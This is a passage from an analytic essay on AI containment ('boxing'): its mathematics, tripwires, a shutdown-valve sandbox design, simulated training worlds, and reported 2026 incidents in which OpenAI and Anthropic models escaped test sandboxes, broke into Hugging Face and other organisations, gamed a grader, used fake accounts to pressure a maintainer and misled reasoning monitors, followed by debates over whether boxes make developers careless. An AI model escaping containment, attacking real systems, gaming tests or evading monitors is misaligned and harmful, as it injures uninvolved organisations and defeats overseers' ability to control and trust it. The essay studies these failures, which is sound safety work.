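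Safety measures for AI may well share flaws. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven ways of making an AI safe by training or design and asked which of seven conditions would defeat each one. Three of the easiest to apply to current models, including training on human ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned. Dung and Mai call this theoretical comparison exploratory, and they didn't measure how often the methods fail together.

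Their argument supports containment, though they didn't assess it. Training that gives an AI the wrong goals doesn't weaken the box, so the box may still work when training has failed. A mediocre box can therefore reduce risk more than a second training method that fails less often. Suppose training fails 10% of the time. Adding a box that fails half the time, independently of training, reduces the total risk to 5%. Adding a second training method that fails only 10% of the time, but fails in nine of every ten cases where the first does, reduces it only to 9%.

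A flaw shared by several safeguards is more serious when the system they contain is intelligent. In a power plant, the safeguards fail together when an accident exposes the flaw. If the flaw has a 5% chance of existing and is exposed in only one run in 1,000, it adds 0.005% to the risk of a run. An AI that wants to get out will look for the flaw and use it. If it can find the flaw, the added risk is the full 5%. Turchin reports that Yudkowsky objects to multiplying small probabilities for a similar reason: a powerful enough agent will get through or around every stage.

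A flaw that defeats several layers of containment at once is often outside the layers themselves. Several sandboxes on one computer may all rely on the same core of the operating system, so a single bug there can open them all. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of Linux that nobody disclosed for nearly a decade. An engineer who can both switch off the monitors and open the sandbox creates the same kind of weakness. And if people act on the AI's answers, it can affect the world outside the sandbox without breaching any of the software.

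Builders can reduce the problem by making the layers as different as possible. Babcock and colleagues advise combining tools of different types, such as an air gap, a virtual machine and a programming language that rules out certain errors, because tools of the same type tend to share weaknesses. Giving different people control of different layers, as prisons do, would help in the same way.

### Time and warning

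A box that will eventually fail still provides a delay. Even one with a 1% chance of failing each week would probably last a year, and researchers can learn a lot in that time. *How Do We Align an AGI* recommends using the time to repeat tests indefinitely instead of putting the system online, although it predicts that overconfident managers will eventually force a release. Other researchers are studying how to get useful work from AI systems they don't trust.

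Operators can also limit how often they use the system. Turchin imagines an oracle with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each time it answers. Asking it 1,000 carefully chosen questions would leave about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, while asking 100,000 would make disaster almost certain. This limit suits a system reserved for a few hard scientific problems, but not a commercial assistant that answers millions of questions a day.

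A box may be most valuable when a system tries to escape and fails, because the attempt can be strong evidence that the system is dangerous. Without the box, the first attempt might have succeeded. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous. If a dangerous system has a 10% chance of making an attempt that the keepers catch, and a safe one has a 0.1% chance of doing something that looks the same, then catching an attempt raises the chance that the system is dangerous to 96%.

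Alarms also make it riskier for the AI to search for a way out. Suppose each attempt on a layer has a 10% chance of working. An AI that can keep trying unnoticed will get through sooner or later. If half of its failed attempts set off an alarm and the keepers then shut it down for good, its chance of getting through falls to about 18%. The keepers can also add fake escape routes that only set off an alarm, to expose an AI that is looking for weaknesses.

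This works against an impatient AI, or one that misjudges its chances. A more capable AI might recognise the fake escape routes and wait until it was almost sure of success. Turchin hopes to catch it earlier. He borrows the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's idea that an AI can't start hiding its thoughts until it has decided to, so the decision itself may be briefly visible. But he concedes that this moment might last only a millisecond, and that most current systems are too opaque for anyone to read such a thought.

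False alarms are also a problem. If safe systems set off the alarm 5% of the time instead of 0.1%, an alarm raises the chance that a system is dangerous to only 33%. Developers who have investigated a few harmless cases may start to ignore the alarm or switch it off, which Babcock and colleagues thought could be disastrous.

### An escape route to the off switch

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) suggests giving an AI the main goal of getting itself switched off, and the secondary goal of helping its users if it can't. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, with an off switch between them. Engineers would make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak. An AI with worrying abilities could then break out of the inner sandbox and shut itself down, which would also serve as an alarm. A less capable AI would have to stay inside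 and do its work.

Engineers need a separate way out for each ability that worries them. If they fear the AI will get unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public web page and tell the AI that visiting it once will shut the AI down. If they fear manipulation, they can open the inner sandbox to any AI that solves a set of puzzles about what people are thinking. The puzzles must be easier than manipulating a real person.

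Conitzer sketches a proof that, given four assumptions, this would keep dangerous AI from existing. Suppose manipulation becomes dangerous at skill level 80, and the puzzles open the inner sandbox at level 50.

1. The engineers have thought of every dangerous ability and given each one an easier way out, as they have here.
2. Developers test a system between levels 50 and 80 before they test one above 80. If they jump from 45 to 85, they get no warning.
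3. The system between those levels really does go straight to the switch.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and describes how they could fail. Training may produce an AI with a different goal from the one the developers intended. An AI that does want to be off might cause great damage in the process, or first change the world to make sure it stays off. After a shutdown, developers may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system repeatedly until it is dangerous. If the inner sandbox holds for years, people may come to depend on the AI before it suddenly escapes and shuts down. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI will solve either immediately or never.

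The proposal improves on an ordinary tripwire because a more capable AI would be better at setting off the alarm, not better at avoiding it. The third assumption is the hardest to meet. Developers need a box because they can't check what goals their training has produced, yet this box works only if the AI has one particular goal. It could still be a useful extra layer, since the outer sandbox would often still protect them if it failed.

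### Training in a simulated world

Developers can also restrict what an AI knows. *the leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk in which David Chalmers proposed creating AI inside simulated worlds, where humans could watch it evolve. There would be no "red pills", which in the film *The Matrix* reveal to people that their world is a simulation.

Jacob Cannell developed the idea in 2022 in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. Developers would measure alignment through a series of tests inside a simulation, then improve their designs over many rounds, as engineers do with other technologies. They could, for example, let one agent gain power over all the others and see how it treats them. An AI that doesn't know humans exist has no reason to fake good behaviour for them, so these tests might address the problem of low detection rates by catching dangerous systems that would recognise an ordinary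 test.

Simulations can also expose misunderstandings in an AI that knows about people. Turchin gives the example of a home robot that cuts off its owner's head because he asked it to remove all the round objects from the room. The robot isn't trying to deceive anyone, so it would make the same mistake in a simulation, where nobody would get hurt.

This approach would be hard to extend to the most capable and useful systems, because large language models already know a great deal about people. An AI that grew up in an invented world might design games or imaginary landscapes, but it couldn't treat a human disease without learning about humans. Once it had learned about them, it would no longer be the ignorant system that passed the tests. Babcock and colleagues noticed a similar conflict in teaching an AI human values, because the AI needs to learn what people want and that knowledge would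 also help it manipulate them.

Nobody knows how much an AI could work out for itself. The 2017 guidelines cite Yudkowsky's speculation that a superintelligence could learn a great deal about the world from very little data, and contrast it with the view of Dileep George, co-founder of an AI company, that knowledge requires long and gradual observation. A crude simulation reveals less about the outside world but may leave out the situations that matter for alignment, while a realistic one needs far more computing power and contains more clues. Chalmers became more cautious in *The Singularity*, the paper that followed the talk, where he wrote that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world would almost certainly manage it.

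Simulated worlds therefore look most useful for comparing training methods on systems of limited ability. Developers could train many small agents with different methods, see which agents behave well after they gain power, and use the best method on a system meant for the real world. They would still have to find out whether a method that works on an AI that has never heard of people also works on one that has read most of what people have written.

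## What happened when companies confined their models in 2026

For most of its history, the debate about boxing relied almost entirely on thought experiments, role-playing games and lists of flaws in commercial software. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI models had gone beyond limits meant to contain them. The models mostly ran in the kind of ordinary sandbox that Babcock and colleagues classed as light containment. None was behind an air gap, and none was a superintelligence.

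The worst cases occurred during tests of hacking ability, which are unusually hard to contain. Evaluators ask a model to break into a dummy system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To find out the most it can do, they switch off the safeguards that would normally block its actions or make it refuse. The box is then almost the only protection left against a model they have told to attack computers.

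### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was running a difficult hacking test on several models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company intended the agents to work separately, in sandboxes where they could install some software but could not reach the internet. They got online anyway, exchanged messages with one another and broke into other organisations' systems. A model that OpenAI had built for research and never meant to release caused most of the trouble.

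At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the test, copied private test data into a public dataset. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also got into four accounts at four other services. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

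Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, when it knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it but not which one. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. It fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

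Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers. For a time, the attacking model, which was meant to be confined, was under fewer restrictions than the released models Hugging Face was trying to use.

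The agents did all this to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the breach. Many agents already had the right answer but carried on for days because they wrongly thought the grader would require more. None of it improved their scores. Babcock and colleagues imagined a similar case in 2016, in which a game-playing AI broke out of its console because it could get a higher score outside.

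Copies of the same model also behaved differently. One agent paused after noting that the attack was unauthorised, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Researchers who had tested only a few copies might have missed the ones that would take part.

OpenAI had some warning before the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff had rebuilt it by July 8, and the agents were back online that day. The people leading the repair hadn't understood what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company missed several signs and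 failed to act on them.

Afterwards, OpenAI encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and alignment, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It is building more isolated sandboxes. It also now requires that the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored when the model uses tools in training or tests. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

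### Boxes with the door open

OpenAI's news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them had reached the real systems of three organisations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open, so Claude didn't have to break through anything to get out.

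Models that got outside their confinement did real damage. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with the same name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's system, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

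Anthropic at first called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had kept saying that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 session with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had seemed to behave best, also continued in most reruns. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

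The open connection therefore explains how the models got out but not what they did next. Anthropic attributes their later actions to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

In July, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and relied on the model to stay within its task. The model went outside its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm, and concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.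 AISI paused its riskiest tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It could resume most of them by October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, while six in 141,006 is about 0.004%. The tests differed in difficulty, in the models used and in how easy the internet was to find, so neither figure is a general failure rate for boxes. But even at the lower rate, a developer that runs 100,000 tests can expect about four failures.

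### Smaller breaches

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers narrower restrictions, where Claude could use the web but a website or one of Claude's own tools limited what it could do there. Claude ran commands on a server it should not have controlled, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

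OpenAI paused a different unreleased model in July after it left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Earlier in the year, Anthropic had put an early version of Claude Mythos in a sandbox and told it to try to escape. It succeeded, and Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* reports that the researcher in charge found out when the model emailed them. The escape itself shows only that the model was able to get out, since it was following instructions, but nobody had asked it to then describe the escape on several obscure public websites, as it did.

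### How long it took to notice

| Case | First known breach | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | May 26 | An OpenAI team within days, but the alert that led the company to stop the tests came on July 19 | 54 days |
| Agents run code at Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face, between July 13 and 16 | 2 to 5 days |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, on July 23 and 24 | About 3 months |
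| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months |

Hugging Face, defending itself against an attacker it didn't know, noticed the attack much sooner than either developer noticed what its own models were doing. But the two victims of Anthropic's models that the company could reach in July had not detected anything.

The fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, came to light only because Anthropic was assembling records for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four. That is reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, but few other developers have published anything comparable. The public learns of a breach only if someone keeps the logs, searches them properly and publishes the findings. Verma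 (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection has fallen behind what the models can do, and that developers can't contain behavior they don't detect.

Better monitoring would have shortened some of these delays. OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning of many models, but not in the tests that went wrong. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident.

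Anthropic tried a similar exercise, with a more worrying result. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. But the AI monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. Yudkowsky's game was about an AI that persuades its gatekeeper to release it. No human gatekeeper in these accounts let a model out, but in this case a model's reasoning misled the monitors meant to judge it. The model may not have been trying to mislead them.

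### A sandbox made weak on purpose

Whether a box leaks depends on how strong it is and on whether the system inside tries to get out. In November Anthropic published a test of the second. It ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives the results:

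| Model | Scenarios in which it used something from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These figures measure how inclined the models are to leave a sandbox. A low figure in a sandbox that is easy to leave doesn't show that a proper sandbox could contain a model that tried to get out.

A model's inclination to escape still affects how often it gets out of an imperfect box. Suppose a box fails to stop one attempt in ten. A model that makes an attempt in 39% of scenarios would get out in 3.9% of them, and a model that makes one in 3.1% would get out in 0.31%. Escapes become more than twelve times rarer with no change to the box. With 1,000 such scenarios a day, though, the second model would still get out about three times a day.

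The calculation treats attempts as random. A model that waits for a better opportunity might never take the bait in Anthropic's test, and could be more dangerous than one that took it 39% of the time. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment remains low. But Anthropic also found that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

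The same doubt applies to the AISI incident. When researchers recreated the incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

### When the model suspects a test

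In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Researchers can therefore learn much less from a boxed model about how it behaves when it suspects nothing, though considering the possibility doesn't mean the model was sure of it or acted differently because of it.

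For example, suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 2% of the time when it doesn't. If researchers run 1,000 tests and the model suspects none of them, they should see about 20 cases of misbehaviour. If it suspects 96% of them, only 40 tests can reveal the problem, and there is about a 45% chance that all 1,000 results will look clean. By the earlier arithmetic, a pass under those conditions should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

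Anthropic has looked for the effect of this awareness using tools that inspect a model's internal workings as well as its words. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema (2026) discusses these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed those choices, or in which direction. That is a serious gap, because the 43% figure could mean that the model was either more or less careful than usual.

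Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, shares the common worry that a model may behave well only in tests. In the summer's incidents, Mythos 5 attacked the real internet, treating it as a test. Evaluators could therefore dismiss good behaviour as put on for a test and excuse bad behaviour because the model thought it was in one, and learn nothing from either.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They saw similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. This seems right, and it means that when a model suspects a test, its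 failures are still informative, though its passes are less reliable evidence.

Making the box stronger may make this worse, because a computer with no internet, a fictional company and a hidden piece of text looks very much like a test. AISI gave its agents internet access partly for realism, which caused problems. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have enough access to a model's internals to counter awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put into words, including by steering those internals during a test. If that works, evaluators could keep models off the internet and still learn something.

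### What the leaks count for

The OpenAI case is the best evidence so far for people who think no box can hold an AI smarter than its keepers. They predict this kind of failure: OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and it failed because of flaws nobody knew about. The agents weren't even superintelligent, yet they got out again less than a day after the repair in early July.

Anthropic's break-ins support the argument much less, because an open connection will let out a stupid program as easily as a clever one. Those were ordinary security errors, and so were some of OpenAI's, such as failing to pass on a warning from May. None of these cases tested an air gap or an oracle limited to a few bits. There is also some evidence against the argument. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a search of recent tests that ran inside the company's own sandbox software. The search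 found that models had used various faulty settings, but found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside.

These events lend more support to the do-not-build argument. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a rule about releases would not have stopped it. The model also failed Christiano's test, because when it had an opportunity and nobody was watching, it harmed strangers to get a better score. In July, OpenAI acted at different times like each of the two laboratories that Arbital contrasts. Early in the month it patched the box and restarted the same model without understanding what had happened. Later it locked the model away and began changing how it trains the model's successors, in line with Arbital's advice.

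But two of the models in Anthropic's cases, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were also in use outside the company. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the generally released model of the same class as Mythos 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. So a model can be too risky to test without safeguards in an insecure sandbox and still be acceptable to release with them. Builders who ask whether they would trust a system outside the box therefore have to specify which safeguards it would have.

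That finding supports the case for containment, because it suggests that the missing layers would have worked. Supporters can also point out that the developers learned a great deal about their models' faults while the damage was still small. But much of that damage fell on organisations that had nothing to do with the tests, as Lu had warned.

The limited harm is weaker evidence that boxing works than it seems. The agents had full control of a server at Hugging Face and administrator access at OpenAI, and they used it to look for the answers to a test. Nothing in the accounts suggests that they were trying to do lasting damage or stay out of confinement. Hugging Face's defences stopped the activity on its own systems, but for several days the harm was limited mainly by the agents' narrow goal. An agent with broader goals and the same access could have done much more harm, and the models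 have become more capable since July. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that their strongest internal models can be released safely.

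## Whether boxes make builders careful or careless

A box also affects the people who build AI. Developers who get used to restricting their models may become more careful in general, or they may run systems they would otherwise have been afraid to run. Researchers were arguing about this years before the breaches of 2026, which give some support to both sides.

### The precedent set by WebGPT

In the 2022 argument over WebGPT, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, criticized the project. Jacob Hilton, who had led it at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano defended it.

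Habryka was concerned about the example OpenAI was setting, not about WebGPT itself, which could follow links but couldn't fill in forms. (By convention, following a link changes nothing on a website, but a LessWrong commenter noted that on many sites it can delete files or ban users.) Habryka thought OpenAI's main job was to be "a clear leader" in taking obvious precautions, which he hoped would include boxing. He feared that the attitude of dropping a precaution because the burden seemed "kinda high" would lead to human extinction.

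In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton considered the worry that WebGPT would encourage people to let AI out of the box. He thought the case for it was weak, because AI needs less access to do harm as it becomes more capable. Only severe restrictions would then help much, and they would hinder research more than he could justify. In the short term, he saw an advantage in giving models some access, because problems would appear while the stakes were low and organisations would get practice in dealing with them. He still wanted developers to assess the risks before each project, monitor the models, and think carefully before training them on tasks that require real effects in the world.

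Habryka replied that if a capable model can do great harm with very little access, developers should restrict access a lot, however inconvenient that is. He also thought milder restrictions would help by making it harder for a model to learn about the outside world and how to manipulate people. Hilton's argument is good against the heaviest kinds of containment but weak against the lightest, because an ordinary firewall around a test takes so little effort that even a small expected benefit justifies it.

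Hilton and Habryka also disagreed about a possible period in which AI could do serious damage but couldn't yet escape from a sandbox. Boxing habits would matter most then. Hilton wasn't persuaded that this was a good reason to worry about precedents, while Habryka thought most plans for aligning AI depended on such a period. The events of 2026 favour Habryka's view, because closing the open connection would probably have been enough to contain the Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems. But OpenAI's agents found their own way out, so the period may be short.

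Christiano objected to routinely keeping models offline. He thought the main effect would be to raise how capable a system has to be before people consider it dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with web access starts to do visible harm at level 50 on some scale of ability, and a model without it at level 80. If every developer keeps its models offline, nobody sees one do harm until level 80. A single leak could then put a level 79 model online before anyone has had to deal with a level 50 one there. Christiano preferred people to see models misbehave early, when they would do very little damage.

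His objection assumes that people judge danger by the harm they have seen. If they judged it by ability, a boxed model at level 60 would worry them as much as a connected one. Developers now test models' hacking ability, which helps them judge danger this way. But OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models only after its agents had broken into another company, so visible harm still seems to affect developers' decisions more than test scores do.

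It is hard to know how much of a precedent WebGPT set, because Facebook's researchers had described a language model with access to a search engine six months earlier. That model only wrote a query and received documents, whereas WebGPT could start new searches and click on links. Even if OpenAI had boxed WebGPT, other developers would have had Facebook's example to build on.

### False confidence

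Christiano's worry is related to a more general objection, that people take more risks when they feel protected. Seat belts are the usual example. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites Peltzman's 1975 finding that seat belt laws were associated with more aggressive driving, which cancelled part of the protection.

Whether a box helps depends on how much harm it stops and how many extra risks its builders take because they have it. If a box stops 90% of the harm, its builders would have to take ten times as many risks to cancel the benefit. If it stops 20%, they would need to take only 25% more.

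Overestimating the box is worse. Suppose the builders think it stops 90% of the harm, so they run ten times as many dangerous tests, expecting the same overall risk as before. If the box stops only half the harm, the true risk is five times what it was without a box. Drivers have accident statistics to correct them, but builders have no such record for a system that tries to escape, so they could be badly wrong for a long time.

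Safety researchers have warned that their own work could make developers less careful. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which describes a way to inspect a model's internal states and adjust its behaviour, warns that the method may make people less concerned about deceptive models and so encourage developers or countries to race harder. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that safety work can sometimes bring AI risks on sooner, and asks researchers to show that their work reduces total risk rather than report only a safety score. Neither paper measured how often these effects occur.

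Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated the size of a similar effect in an economic model of three competing companies. When every company has to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, they all race faster and lose part of the benefit, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 53.6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, and the model has no boxes in it, so the figures are weak evidence about any real company. They do show that people can compensate for a safety measure without cancelling all of its benefit.

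The breaches of 2026 partly fit the objection. After OpenAI's agents crashed the service, staff repaired it without understanding what the agents were doing. People who trust a box may well mistake an escape for an ordinary fault, though poor communication could also explain the error here.

But evaluators can also put too much trust in things other than boxes. AISI, for instance, trusted Mythos 5 itself to stay within its task. Getting rid of boxes wouldn't prevent overconfidence, because evaluators would still have to rely on something else.

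### Did rejecting boxes let companies off?

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plug-ins that would let GPT-4 browse the web and use other websites. In the comments on *GPT-4 Plugs In*, a post about the announcement, the LessWrong user Lone Pine partly blamed people who worry about AI safety.

In Lone Pine's account, Yudkowsky warned in the early 2000s that AI would kill everyone. When technology optimists suggested putting it in a box, he explained, correctly in Lone Pine's view, why that wouldn't work. Twenty years later the optimists agreed with him and didn't bother with boxes, which astonished the safety community. Lone Pine thought a strong push for boxing might have delayed web access for chatbots by a year or two, or indefinitely, though nobody could know. Lone Pine found it strange to complain that companies hadn't boxed their models when "no one ever said" they needed to.

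Some people had said so. Babcock and colleagues recommended practical boxes in 2016 and 2017, Arbital advised developers to air-gap any AI under development, and Habryka had asked OpenAI to set an example the year before. But the best-known argument about boxing was that it would fail, and this discouraged people. One person who replied to Lone Pine had proposed training an AI on data that didn't mention humans or computers, testing it in a sandbox, and selling the games and artwork it produced. Safety researchers objected that the plan wouldn't work for the most superhuman systems and advised against trying it. A few months later, by this person's account, they decided it sounded reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

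The argument may have had some influence inside OpenAI too. Hilton started from the idea that a more capable AI needs less access to do harm, which is a milder form of the claim that no box can hold a superintelligence. He used it to explain why he wouldn't restrict a much weaker model. Christiano said he had told the WebGPT team that the case for risk seemed very weak, and that they probably wouldn't have gone ahead if it had been strong, so at least one decision may have been open to argument. Another participant in the 2022 discussion couldn't name anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who seemed interested in extensive boxing, and knew of only a small minority at DeepMind.

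Yudkowsky and Soares think commercial incentives would have connected the models anyway. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they point out that small developers attach each new model to every tool they can as soon as they can. They also think a company that tightly constrained its AI would lose control of the future to a more reckless one.

The history of GPT-4 supports the skeptics of boxing. OpenAI released it with no knowledge of anything after September 2021 and no way to act outside its chat window. *GPT-4 Plugs In* says these limits often destroyed most or all of its practical value. Within two weeks of the release, OpenAI announced plug-ins that lifted both limits. To prevent that, campaigners for boxing would have had to persuade the company to give up much of what customers wanted.

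They would have faced much less resistance over tests, since no customer pays for a hacking test to have an internet connection. After the breaches of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their test environments while still selling products that use the web. They could have tightened them earlier. Lone Pine's charge is therefore weak for chatbots but more plausible for tests, where the worst breaches began. It remains unproven, because developers might have ignored the advice until something went wrong.

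### A climb to Armageddon

In *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) go further than the false-confidence objection and argue that a safety measure can do harm even when it works.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to help her climb. The chalk will get her higher but won't stop her from falling in the end, so anyone who gives it to her may be turning a few broken bones into a death. Cappelen and colleagues think AI may be in the same position, and their argument has four premises:

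1. AI will suffer a safety failure at some point. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they say that other definitions would also work.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide the safety measure than if we don't.
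4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but few people will accept the conclusion. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterile instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

A company might have a model that would cause a disaster this year if it ran outside a box. The company boxes it for three years and keeps making it more capable. When the box fails, the world faces a much more dangerous system than it would have faced at the start. Christiano had a similar worry about leaks, but he didn't assume that a leak was certain.

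That assumption matters a great deal. If a failure now would do 100 units of damage and a failure in three years would do 300, the box is still worth having if it reduces the chance of the later failure to less than one in three. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough as the possible damage grows, because every precaution depends at some point on fallible people or devices. It is also harder to make a system almost perfectly safe than to do damage with enormous power, since almost any careless use will do. If AI improves safety and increases destructive power equally, safety will sometimes fall behind by chance, and a single lapse may be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can control an ever more powerful AI forever, but they are less convincing if developers stop at some level of ability.

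The third premise is the weakest when the safety measure is a box. Chalk helps the climber get higher, but a box doesn't make a model more capable. The developers do that, and if they leave the model unchanged for three years, it will be no more powerful when the box fails than when they built it.

Cappelen and colleagues accept a similar exception for handles fixed to the rock. Handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down, so they could be a great idea even if she climbs higher. A box with an alarm and an off switch is more like a handle than like chalk. An online commenter on their paper pointed out that the main safety measure people argue for is pausing or halting development. That would keep the climber on the ground, and nothing in the argument counts against it.

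Focusing on the first failure causes another difficulty, which the philosophers illustrate with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will be the one on the town, which kills 15 times as many people, but the total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should obviously save it. They answer that later AI disasters aren't certain, as the later attacks are, and that an early disaster might prompt people to take precautions.

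An early disaster then helps only if it makes people stop or slow down. If they add safety measures and carry on building, the same argument counts against those measures. Cappelen and colleagues call it somewhat naive to hope that a larger failure would end AI development for good, though they admit they have no conclusive argument against it. It is at least as hard to be confident that a smaller failure would. But the breaches of 2026 led OpenAI to pause part of its training even though they killed nobody, so people can learn something from failures far below the 10,000-death threshold.

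### What builders do with the extra time

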